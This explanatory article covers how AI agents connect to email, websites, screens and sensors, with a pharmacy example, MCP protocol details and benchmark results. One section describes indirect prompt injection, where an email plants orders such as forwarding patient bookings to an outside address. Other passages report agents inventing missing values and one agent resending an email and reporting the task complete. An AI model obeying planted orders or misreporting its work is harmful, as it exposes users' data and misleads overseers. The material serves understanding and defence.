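# Connecting AI agents to email, websites, sensors and tools, and deciding when they act

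## What connecting an agent to its surroundings involves

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model requests and returning the results to it. On its own, a language model only turns input, mostly text, into text, so it cannot open a mailbox or read a thermometer. While it works, an agent can get information about the world and change things there only through connections that somebody has built to email, calendars, web pages, screens, sensors and other programs.

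Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly in its engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The word "autonomously" distinguishes an agent from an ordinary script, which also calls other programs, but in an order that a programmer fixed beforehand. In an agent, the model picks each step after receiving the result of the last one.

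The *context* is all the text, images and other data the model receives when it produces its next output. An email in the mailbox has no influence on that output until something copies it into the context. The *host application* is the program that runs the agent, assembles its context and executes its tool calls. Engineers often use the term "harness" instead, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as the software scaffolding around a model, including the loop, the tools and the guardrails. A *tool* is an operation the model can request, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. The host application gives the model a *tool description* for each tool, with its name, a plain-language explanation and the format of its arguments.

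An *event* is a recorded change outside the agent, such as a new email or a sensor reading above a limit. A *trigger* is the event, schedule or condition that starts an agent's run. Many events do not start a run. *Untrusted input* is content in the agent's context that someone other than the user or the operator (the person or company that set the agent up) could have written or altered. Even an honest supplier's email is untrusted input, because a dishonest stranger could have written to the same address.

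### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the loop that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs on. Other agents follow the same pattern. The host application first assembles the context, which consists of standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The request is only structured text containing a tool's name and arguments, and nothing happens in the outside world until the host application acts on it. The host executes the call, appends the output to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool request.

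In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model first requests a command that prints the file. The host runs the command, and the model's next input contains the previous input, the model's request and the file's text.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give the formal version. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the context. The context is the whole history up to that point:

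cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In the formula, text that a tool fetched at the second step is still part of the input at the twentieth, and can still affect what the model does. Codex implements this directly by resending the conversation history with every request.

The history cannot grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) for a single call. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. Long contexts also reduce accuracy well before the limit is reached. Anthropic reports that models recall information from the context less reliably as it grows. So when an agent is connected to a mailbox with ten years of messages, the model has only what the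 host application and its own earlier requests have put in the context at each step.

### One email at a pharmacy

An imaginary pharmacy has an AI agent connected to a mailbox, a calendar, a supplier's website and a temperature sensor in the vaccine refrigerator. The pharmacist is the user. The agent has standing instructions to handle supplier correspondence and leave replies as drafts.

On Monday morning the supplier emails to say that Tuesday's flu vaccine delivery will arrive on Thursday. The new message is an event. The pharmacy has set the host application to start a run whenever mail arrives, so the event is also a trigger. The host assembles a context from the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and a short notice of the new message's sender and subject line, then calls the model.

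The model requests the tool that reads a message, and the host fetches the email and adds its text to the context. On the second call, the model requests the week's calendar entries, and the host adds them. They include a vaccination clinic on Wednesday afternoon with eighteen bookings. On the third call, the model requests a draft reply asking whether the supplier could send at least twenty doses by Wednesday noon. The host saves the draft and adds a confirmation to the context. On the fourth call, the model requests no tool and writes a message telling the pharmacist that the delivery is delayed, the clinic is at risk, and a reply is waiting for approval.

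In total, the agent made four model calls and three tool calls, none of which the pharmacist asked for. No programmer had written a rule linking late deliveries to vaccination bookings. The model could connect the two because the text about both was in its context by the third call. If it hadn't checked the calendar, it would probably have drafted a polite acknowledgement, and the clinic would have run short.

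### Perceiving, acting and starting

What an agent can perceive, what it can do and what makes it start are separate matters, though product descriptions tend to use the word "connected" for all three.

Suppose the assistant can read the refrigerator's sensor, but nothing in the host application starts a run when the temperature rises. If the refrigerator fails on Saturday night, the sensor records the rise, but the agent has perception without a trigger, so it does nothing until somebody asks it a question on Monday. A trigger would start a run on Saturday night, but the run would achieve nothing unless the agent also had a tool for messaging the pharmacist. The mailbox can serve all three purposes. New mail starts a run, the model reads the messages, and replies go out through the same account. Even so, each of these needs its own software and its own permission, and the pharmacy could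 grant one without the others.

Perceiving and acting overlap in practice. In the pharmacy, the model received the calendar entries only because it requested them, and most of what an agent perceives similarly depends on what it did a moment earlier. Opening a web page also sends the site's owner a request, including any information in the web address, so a tool that only fetches pages can carry data out of the pharmacy.

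### From research prototypes to always-on assistants

The loop in its present form owes much to ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published in October 2022. They gave PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, a few handwritten examples in which written reasoning alternated with actions and their results. The reasoning steps, which they called thoughts, only added text to the context for later steps to use. For factual questions, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase within it, and finish with an answer. The gains on these questions were modest. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without actions. On FEVER, a test of checking claims, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 58.9% for actions alone and 56.3%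 for reasoning alone. The kinds of error changed more than the scores did. In a hand-labelled sample of HotpotQA failures, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, which cannot happen when a model works from memory.

ReAct did far better in simulated environments, beating earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a mock online store. The reason is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the prompt's examples and the task, and reports that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. This is a serious objection to the claim that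 interleaving thoughts with actions improves planning, but a much weaker objection to using the loop, since a model still needs some way to request an action and receive the result.

ReAct relied on examples in the prompt. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained the model itself to call tools, with very little human labelling. They had GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, go through a large body of web text and propose places where a tool call might help. Their software ran the proposed calls and kept only those that made the following text easier to predict by at least a threshold τ, that is, those for which L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. Here L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it has the call and its result, and L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result. They then trained the model on the same text with the remaining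 calls inserted. When the trained model wrote a call, the software paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let it continue.

Toolformer could use five tools: a calculator, a calendar that gave the date, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 40.4%, against 7.5% for plain GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. But Toolformer could not have handled the pharmacy's email, which required reading a message and then checking a calendar. Schick and colleagues generated the training calls independently of one another, so the training data contained no examples of one tool's output feeding the next, and they allowed at most one call per input in their tests.

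Commercial models soon took up both ideas. In June 2023 OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to detect when a request called for a tool and to return the arguments in a set format. Given a request to email Anya about coffee, the model would return a call to an email function, with fields for the recipient and the text. Willison, in *OpenAI*, a blog note from the same day, called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern, in which the developer's code runs the function and passes back the result. Developers still had to write a separate connector for each service. In November 2024 Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a shared open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for connecting host applications to tools and data sources.

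The work described so far still assumed that a person would type a request. Chase (2025), in *Introducing ambient agents*, argued for agents that respond to a stream of events instead, and released an email assistant as the first example. OpenClaw, which TechRadar's *What is OpenClaw?* traces to November 2025, made this kind of agent available to people willing to run the host program themselves. By default, it wakes every thirty minutes and reads through a checklist, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. Large companies followed in 2026. Meta launched Muse, which can send email and book travel, according to Associated Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). OpenAI's Dots, unveiled in late September, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI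 agent*. Anthropic's Claude Duet, still a research preview, watches a user's connected apps and flags what needs attention without waiting for a prompt, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*.

### Other people's text

The supplier's email about a late delivery was useful to the pharmacy because it led the agent to check the calendar and write a draft that nobody had asked for. But the email could instead have contained an instruction to forward the week's patient bookings to an outside address. The host application treats both as the body of a message. Both enter the same context as the pharmacist's instructions, and the model has to work out from the text and its labels which sentences are facts to use and which are orders to follow. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants orders in content like this email, and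 the agent obeys them as if the user had given them.

When OpenAI launched function calling, it cited a working demonstration in which untrusted data from a tool's output led a model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to use information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any step with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase. The pharmacy's drafts follow the second piece of advice. The first is harder to apply to a mailbox, because even a trustworthy mail-reading tool returns messages from anyone who knows the address. If the pharmacy blocked mail from strangers, it would also miss messages from the new customer and the supplier's replacement driver.

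## How an agent calls external tools

The pharmacy's agent made three tool calls when it read the supplier's email, checked the calendar and saved a draft. Each call followed the same steps, a mechanism developers call *function calling*.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the pharmacist asks whether the supplier has warned of any other late deliveries since the start of September. The agent has a tool for searching the mailbox, and the model's context contains this description of it:

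```json
{
  "name": "search_mailbox",
  "description": "Search the pharmacy's mailbox. Returns the ID, sender, subject and date of matching messages, but not their text. Use read_message for the text.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string", "description": "Words to look for" },
      "after": { "type": "string", "description": "Earliest date, YYYY-MM-DD" },
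      "max_results": { "type": "integer", "maximum": 50 }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The model uses the name and description to determine whether the tool suits the request. `inputSchema` defines the arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields that data may contain and their types. Only `query` is required here. The host application sends this tool's definition with every call to the model, along with the definitions of all other loaded tools.

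The model responds with a request:

```json
{
  "name": "search_mailbox",
  "arguments": { "query": "delivery delayed", "after": "2026-09-01" }
}
```

The host parses this text, looks for the tool in its list and compares the arguments with the schema. A request for 500 results would fail at this point, as would a call to a tool named `find_mail`. The host also applies any limits the pharmacy has set on what the agent may do. It then adds the mailbox's access credentials, which the model never needs to see, and sends the query to the mail service. When the reply arrives, the host puts it in the context, labelled as the result of that request:

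```json
{
  "messages": [
    { "id": "m-2291", "from": "orders@supplier.example",
      "subject": "Insulin pens: delivery delayed", "date": "2026-09-14" }
  ]
}
```

On its next turn, the model would probably request `read_message` for `m-2291` and then answer the pharmacist. The answer could still be incomplete, because the search would miss an email saying that Tuesday's vaccines will arrive on Thursday if it didn't contain the word "delayed". The host could not detect this, because every field in the call was valid. A more careful model would search again using only the supplier's address.

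If a call fails, the host has to decide what to show the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool-call section of the MCP specification, distinguishes protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error concerns the request itself, such as an unknown tool name. A tool execution error arrives as an ordinary result marked as a failure, with an explanation such as "must be in the future" for a wrong departure date. The specification recommends passing execution errors to the model, which can often correct its arguments and try again. Hosts may also pass on protocol errors, but models are less likely to recover from them. An amendment, Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, reclassified invalid arguments as execution errors, so the model can now be shown that a date is badly formatted and fix it.

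### What MCP standardises

Function calling fixes the format between the model and its host, but developers still have to write a connector from the host to the mail service. If M applications each need to reach N services and every pair needs its own connector, that takes M × N connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements its side once, which makes M + N implementations. Ten applications and ten services then need 20 implementations instead of 100 connectors. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* identifies this duplicated effort as the problem MCP addresses. *Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding* (2026), a chemistry paper with an appendix on offering scientific software to agents, lists the duplicated parts as schema handling, authentication and logging.

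The pharmacy has one application and four things to connect: a mailbox, a calendar, a supplier's website and a sensor. M × N is therefore four and M + N is five, so MCP would save no work if the pharmacy had to write everything itself. The pharmacy benefits only if someone else has already written the mail and calendar connectors, which is usually the case for popular services.

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. A server is a separate program that wraps one system, such as the calendar, and can run on the same computer as the host or elsewhere. For each server, the host runs a client that exchanges messages only with that server. According to Agentic AI Wiki's *MCP*, this one-to-one arrangement keeps a faulty or malicious server from seeing the host's exchanges with other servers. The host handles the complicated coordination so that servers stay easy to build, according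 to Model Context Protocol's architecture page.

The messages use JSON-RPC, a simple format for asking another program to run a named procedure. A client sends `tools/list` to get a server's tool descriptions and `tools/call` to use a tool. Servers can offer three sorts of thing:

- *Tools* are operations that the model requests, such as `search_mailbox`.
- *Resources* are data with an address, such as the refrigerator's temperature log, which the host can fetch and put in the context without the model having asked.
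- *Prompts* are prepared instructions that a user picks, perhaps from a menu, such as "summarise this week's deliveries".

The protocol does not standardise tool names or the quality of tool descriptions. A mail server and a calendar server could both offer a tool named `search`, and the specification advises the host to add a prefix to tell them apart.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

MCP's first versions suited a host and server running locally better than a large web service. A client had to send a message called `initialize`, agree on a protocol version and exchange lists of capabilities before it could do anything else. The server could then issue a session number for the client to repeat on every later request. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) compares the old and new requests. Under the old rules, a request failed if it reached a copy of the server that had no record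 of the session. Busy services run many copies behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them, so their operators had to share session records between copies or send each client back to the same one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the session's state was also lost if the connection dropped.

The July revision removed both the opening exchange and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can send `server/discover` to learn beforehand what a server supports, but this step is optional. The change was one of the most requested among developers, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Web requests now also include the method and tool name in their headers, so a company's gateway can route or block a call without opening the message body.

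Some work does need memory between calls. If the pharmacy's agent fills an order on the supplier's website, the server must match each item to its order. Under the new rules, a tool such as `create_order` returns a *handle*, such as `ord_7f3a`, which the model passes as an argument to `add_item`. According to the announcement, this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools. However, the model must copy the handle correctly, and a host that shortens a long history could drop it. The specification tells server developers to check on every call that the caller has a right to the order, and to return a clear error for an expired handle so that the model can create a new one.

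Tool lists now include an expiry time and a note on whether shared caches may store them, so clients don't have to fetch the same list repeatedly. Servers should also return the tools in the same order each time. Model providers charge less for the start of the context if they have recently processed the same text, and reordering the tools breaks that match.

The update also changes how a server asks the client a question in the middle of a call. Suppose only ten of the twenty doses are in stock, and the supplier's ordering tool has to check whether to go ahead. Previously, the server sent such a question over a connection that both sides had to keep open. Now the server returns an `input_required` result containing the question, which ends the exchange. The client gets the answer and resends the original call with the answer included. Supabase, a database company quoted in the announcement,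 plans to use this to ask for confirmation of a new project's cost or of a query that would delete data.

The revision also gave optional features a formal home as extensions with their own version numbers. Tasks, for long-running work, is one. Another is MCP Apps, which lets a server supply an interactive page that, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), the host displays in an isolated frame. The maintainers deprecated several older features, which will keep working for at least twelve months. Model Context Protocol's list of changes gives a replacement for each:

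| Deprecated feature | What it did | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Gave a server the folders it should work in | Tool arguments, resource addresses or server settings |
| Sampling | Let a server request text from the host's model | A direct call to a model provider |
| Logging | Sent a server's log messages to the client | Standard error output or OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard |
| HTTP+SSE | Carried messages over the web | Streamable HTTP, a newer transport |
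| Dynamic Client Registration | Registered a client with a login service | Client ID Metadata Documents |

Developers have to rewrite any servers that relied on session numbers. The M + N calculation assumes that the client and server use the same version of the protocol, and many won't for a year or so.

### Direct connectors and command lines

A developer can skip MCP and write code in the host that calls a service's API, the interface it offers to other programs. The host then presents the operation to the model as a tool, with the same kind of description it would have through MCP. This is often simpler when one application uses a few stable services.

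With a command line, the model writes a text command and the host runs it in a shell, the program that executes typed commands. The host describes only the shell, since the model knows programs such as `git`, which manages versions of files, from training. With MCP, the host puts the t
ools' descriptions in the context every time, and practitioners' estimates of the total range from about 3 to 35 times as many tokens as with a command line.

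*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares how many input tokens agents use when they work through an MCP server with 44 tools or through a command-line program. The agents did a six-step task on a private code repository. In thirteen pairs of completed runs with the same harness and model, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Repeat runs of the same setup typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so the paper calls the comparison inconclusive. The harness made a larger difference. With no MCP server attached, the median completed run took 14,660 input tokens in a minimal harness called pi and 410,797 in Claude Code, though the second figure rests on two runs. In an earlier trial with 21 runs, only six agents used the MCP tools exclusively. Others used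 the shell, and four called the website's API directly, so a published MCP figure may describe an agent that hardly used MCP.

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) isolated the effect of format by offering exactly the same operations as MCP tools and as commands. Neither format won consistently. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, scored 20.1% with MCP and 56.7% with commands on the household game ALFWorld, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands in the mock shop WebShop. The two formats' scores never differed by more than 3.8 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the best scorer overall. Format alone seems to matter most for weaker models.

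A shell offers more than another format, however, because one command can chain several programs and loop over hundreds of files. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, measured this on 174 tasks in a simulated software company (TheAgentCompany) and 480 in banking, consulting and law (APEX-Agents). Their results for Claude Opus 4.8 were:

| Interface | TheAgentCompany score | Tokens per task | APEX-Agents score | Tokens per task |
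|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tool calls | 44.9% | 945,000 | 41.1% | 397,000 |
| Code calling the same tools | 52.9% | 406,000 | 40.1% | 337,000 |
| Shell and tools | 67.2% | 569,000 | 47.2% | 396,000 |
| Shell alone | 69.4% | 264,000 | 48.5% | 215,000 |

GPT-5.5 also scored higher with the shell alone than with separate tool calls on both sets. These results are compatible with those of Alier Forment and colleagues, despite first appearances, because removing the shell hurt performance a great deal, while adding tools to an agent that already had a shell brought no detectable gain. But Mak and colleagues had to write the 60 tools for TheAgentCompany because the benchmark had none, and better tools might have narrowed the gap. The shell's advantage was much smaller in professional analysis, which is probably closer to a pharmacy's paperwork. A shell can also run any program its account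 permits, so Mak and colleagues recommend it only where the operator can isolate it. Where rules restrict the agent to an approved list of operations, they recommend code that calls those operations.

### Code that calls the tools

With separate calls, every result passes through the model's context, even if the model needs only a small part of it. Suppose the pharmacist asks when the refrigerator was too warm last month. A sensor that records every five minutes produces 8,640 readings in thirty days, and the model would have to read all of them to find the few above 8 °C. Alternatively, it can write a short program that calls the sensor tool, filters the readings and prints the periods above the limit, so that only the printed lines enter the context.

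Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes *programmatic tool calling*, in which a model calls tools from code it writes. The developer marks which tools the code may call, and the platform turns them into Python functions. The model then writes a program that runs in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the system. At each tool call, the program pauses while the host executes the call and returns the result to it. The model receives the program's output only after the program finishes. In Anthropic's example, the program finds which of twenty employees exceeded their travel budget, so two or three names enter the model's context instead of more than 2,000 expense entries.

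Anthropic reports that average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, and that accuracy on an internal retrieval test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. The company's better-known figure, a fall from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes from a worked example, not a test. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports 53% lower token overhead with 38 tools on four servers. In tests by Mak and colleagues, total token use fell by 15% to 57%, depending on the model and the tasks, but the score improved in only one of four comparisons. The savings therefore look real, but the gain in accuracy is doubtful.

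One weakness is that the model writes the program before seeing any data. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of these programs ran successfully, compared with 93.3% of separate tool calls. *I-PTC* (2026) addresses this with a persistent notebook, in which the model runs a piece of code, looks at the output and continues. It reports the best or nearly the best accuracy for most models tested, with fewer tokens. The method helps less with email, because a program can pick out messages from the supplier, but the model still has to read them to discover that a vaccine clinic is in trouble.

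### When calls go wrong

Models now usually format tool calls correctly and more often get the content wrong. In *Agent Seer* (2026), which scored calls its software had generated from tool specifications, the main fault was a wrong value in 223 records, the format in 35, the type in 31 and the argument's name in 11. Schema checks catch the rarer faults but miss most wrong values. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a test in which models tended to invent a plausible value for a missing argument when they should have asked the user. For example, an agent that needs a supplier's email address but doesn't have it might well invent one that looks right.

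Better tool descriptions help agents make correct calls. Anthropic added sample calls to its descriptions, showing, for instance, how to write dates and customer numbers, and accuracy on complicated arguments rose from 72% to 90% in its internal tests. Shi and colleagues instead used software that had the model choose an action, then held that choice fixed while the model corrected only the formatting. Scores for Gemini-2.5-Flash rose in all six settings, by up to 9.0 points.

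In *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on business software, agents with access to the documentation recovered from 54.8% of execution errors. Agents that left out part of a task never recovered, presumably because they received no error message. The record of a failed call can also make an agent more likely to repeat it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment on models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, in which such a record raised the probability of repeating the call from 0.06 to 0.54. A description of the failure, generated by the software running the model, removed 76% of the effect. Commercial agents use far larger models, so these numbers may not apply to them.

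Timeouts are harder to handle because the host doesn't know what happened. Suppose the agent sends the supplier an order for twenty doses and no reply arrives. If the order never reached the supplier, the agent should send it again. But if the supplier received the order and the confirmation got lost, sending it again would bring the total to forty doses.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) includes traces of agents duplicating an action by retrying it after an error. GPT-5.4-mini received a server error after an email had already gone out, sent the email again and reported the task complete. When a post to LinkedIn timed out, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list of recent posts before publishing again, but the first post went through late and the announcement appeared twice. These individual cases don't establish a failure rate, but the second shows that checking before a retry does not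 always prevent duplicates.

The more reliable remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the receiving service uses to recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In another trace Opus 5.5 had attached such a key to a post, so repeating the call after a timeout was safe. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the action itself:

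k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash turns its inputs into a short code that is always the same for the same inputs. The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is a period of time, say ten minutes. Two identical orders from one agent within the same period get the same key, and the service ignores the second. But a retry gets a new key if it falls just after the period ends or if the model has reworded the message, which language models readily do. The host can avoid both problems by storing the original request and its key and resending them unchanged. If the service does not support keys, the software can only check, before retrying, whether the action succeeded, and the first attempt can still succeed after that check and produce a duplicate.

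MCP leaves this problem to tool developers. Since July, a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the client has to send it again with a new request number. A call that resumes after `input_required` also gets a new number, so the server cannot use the number to recognise a repeat. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* cites May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. The pharmacy's agent limits the harm by saving its replies as drafts, so the pharmacist can delete a duplicate before anything reaches the supplier.

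## How emails, web pages, screens and sensors become model input

The pharmacy's agent calls `read_message` to read an email, which the mail server stores as a file of headers, markup and encoded attachments. The file looks little like the message on the pharmacist's screen, and software has to convert it into text or images before a model can process it. Web pages, screens and sensor readings need similar conversions. Each conversion leaves something out, and the model's input usually doesn't show what is missing unless the software marks the gap.

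### Emails

An email file begins with headers, which are lines such as From, Date and Subject. The message itself often follows in two versions, one in plain text and one in HTML, the markup language of web pages. Most mail programs display the HTML version. Attachments come last, encoded as long strings of letters and digits. A typical connector decodes all this, keeps a few of the headers and passes the model something like:

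```
From: Supplier Orders <orders@supplier.example>
Date: Mon, 5 Oct 2026 08:12
Subject: Re: Flu vaccine order
Body: Tuesday's delivery will now arrive on Thursday. See schedule.
Attachments: schedule.pdf (84 KB)
```

The connector has dropped the other headers, including Authentication-Results, where the receiving mail server records whether it could confirm that the message came from the domain in the From line. Without this header, the model has little chance of distinguishing the supplier's email from a forgery with the same From line. Dropping the Date header could make the model misread the delivery date. If the supplier wrote "tomorrow" on Monday and the agent read the message on Wednesday, the model might expect the delivery on Thursday instead of Tuesday.

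Other headers identify the message that a reply answers, and mail programs use them to group messages into threads. Most replies also quote the earlier messages in full. If every message in a thread of ten equally long messages does this, the thread contains 55 messages' worth of text. Connectors therefore often remove quoted text by looking for lines that start with ">" or phrases such as "On Monday, the pharmacy wrote". But if the supplier types answers between the lines of the pharmacy's questions, the connector may delete the answers along with the questions. If the connector keeps the quotes, an old "Tuesday" can appear below the new "Thursday", and the model may mistake it for the current day. A sender can also edit quoted text, so a quotation is weak evidence of what the pharmacist originally wrote.

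Converting HTML to plain text removes formatting that can carry meaning. If a supplier crosses out "Tuesday" and types "Thursday" after it, the model may receive "Tuesday Thursday". A stock table can become a line such as "Flu vaccine 20 10", which no longer shows whether the supplier has ten doses or twenty.

Many connectors list attachments by name and leave the model to request their contents. A PDF made by a computer usually contains text that software can extract, but a scanned delivery note is only a picture, so the host must either run text recognition on it or give it to a model that accepts images. A text extractor may return an empty result for a scan, which the model could easily mistake for an empty document.

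### Web pages

Suppose the agent has to order vaccine on the supplier's website. The order form has a quantity box and a Save button. In the page's source, the button might look like this:

```html
<div class="row px-3 mt-2"><button id="b91" class="btn btn-lg"
onclick="saveOrder()"><svg>...</svg>Save</button></div>
```

Browsers also build an *accessibility tree*, a labelled outline of the page for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. The same form is much shorter there:

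```
form "Order 4471"
  textbox "Quantity", value "20"
  button "Save"
```

The third option is a screenshot, which contains the button only as a patch of coloured pixels. Each form suits some pages better than others:

| | Page source | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually the largest, with much layout code | Usually much smaller, growing with the number of elements | Depends on the image's resolution, whatever the page contains |
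| Coverage | Link addresses, form fields and text anywhere in the file, including hidden text | Names, types and states of elements, including those further down the page | Layout, colours, pictures and charts in the visible area |
| Gaps | Content that scripts load later, and the page's appearance | Unlabelled controls and most drawings | Link addresses, closed menus and anything that needs scrolling |
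| Typical error | Taking a hidden or outdated price for the current one | Confusing three controls that all have the name "button" | Misreading a small digit or clicking beside the target |

A screenshot's token count can be estimated from its size in pixels. Models that accept images divide them into small squares and turn each square, or a group of them, into a token. If one token covers 28 by 28 pixels, a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes about 2,600 tokens, whether it shows a bare order form or a crowded catalogue page. An agent that takes a new screenshot after each of a hundred clicks accumulates about 260,000 tokens of images unless the host deletes the old ones.

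Many hosts combine the forms, for example by using the tree to find a button and a screenshot to check that an order went through. If a website's developers labelled its controls badly, the tree may be nearly useless and the agent has to work from the screenshot.

### Pressing a button on a screen

Desktop programs often have no page source for an agent to read, so screen agents rely mostly on pictures. In the original OSWorld, a widely used test of agents on real operating systems, the agent receives screenshots and sometimes an accessibility tree. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the agent responds with mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and key presses.

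To press Save, the model has to match the word to a place in the image, which researchers call *grounding*. Suppose the screen measures 1920 by 1080 pixels and the host shrinks the screenshot to 1280 by 720 to use fewer tokens. The model finds the button and writes its position as ordinary text, such as `click(940, 578)`. The host multiplies both numbers by 1.5 and moves the mouse to (1410, 867) on the real screen. It then clicks and takes a new screenshot so the model can check what happened.

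If the host didn't scale the model's coordinates back up to the real screen, it would click in the wrong place. Smaller errors matter too. A button 30 pixels high on the real screen is only 20 pixels high in the reduced image, so the model misses if it aims more than 10 pixels above or below the button's centre. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives AppAgent, a smartphone agent from 2024, as an example of a system that could identify the right control but still fail because of a small error in position. With an accessibility tree, the host can avoid this problem by numbering the controls and letting the model answer "click 14".

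Clicks can also miss because the page changes after the screenshot is taken. In one test task, a hotel booking page has an advertisement that keeps moving. The model finds the advertisement's close button in the screenshot and gives the correct coordinates, but the button has moved by the time the host clicks. A person would follow it with the mouse.

### OSWorld 2.0

That task comes from *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators released in June 2026. It consists of 108 tasks on a real desktop, with 31 imitation websites for services such as email, banking and team chat. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by reading the rules in a tutorial, collecting receipts from a mailbox, comparing them with bank charges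 and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent works. Some tasks also include a simulated user, a second model that answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts.

The graders check the final state of the computer against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Most checks are ordinary code, though judgements by a language model make up 11.53% of the total score. The results come as two numbers that are easy to confuse. If task *i* has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and there are N tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) gives them as:

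Partial = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Four tasks with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 produce a partial score of 80% and a binary score of 25%. The binary score counts only tasks that pass every checkpoint, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses it for its chart. The binary score is the better guide for the pharmacy because an order with the right product, address and date is still wrong if the quantity is wrong.

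In June the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Scores have risen quickly since. The table combines entries from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard by a data company that helped build the benchmark, with developers' own figures collected by Steel, which tracks published results:

| System | Tasks fully completed | Partial-credit score | Origin of the figures |
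|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, first entry | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset |
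| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not listed | 70.5% | OpenAI, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Google, offline subset, best of three runs |

The offline subset has 82 of the 108 tasks, so the last three rows aren't directly comparable with the others. The two Opus 5 entries, both at maximum effort, differ by 13 points in full completion. The leaderboard includes no explanation, though the benchmark's June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading. Vellum, a software company, reports a third figure for the same model, 39.6%, from Anthropic's own table. These differences are larger than the gaps between the leading models, so the leaderboard isn't enough to determine which is best.

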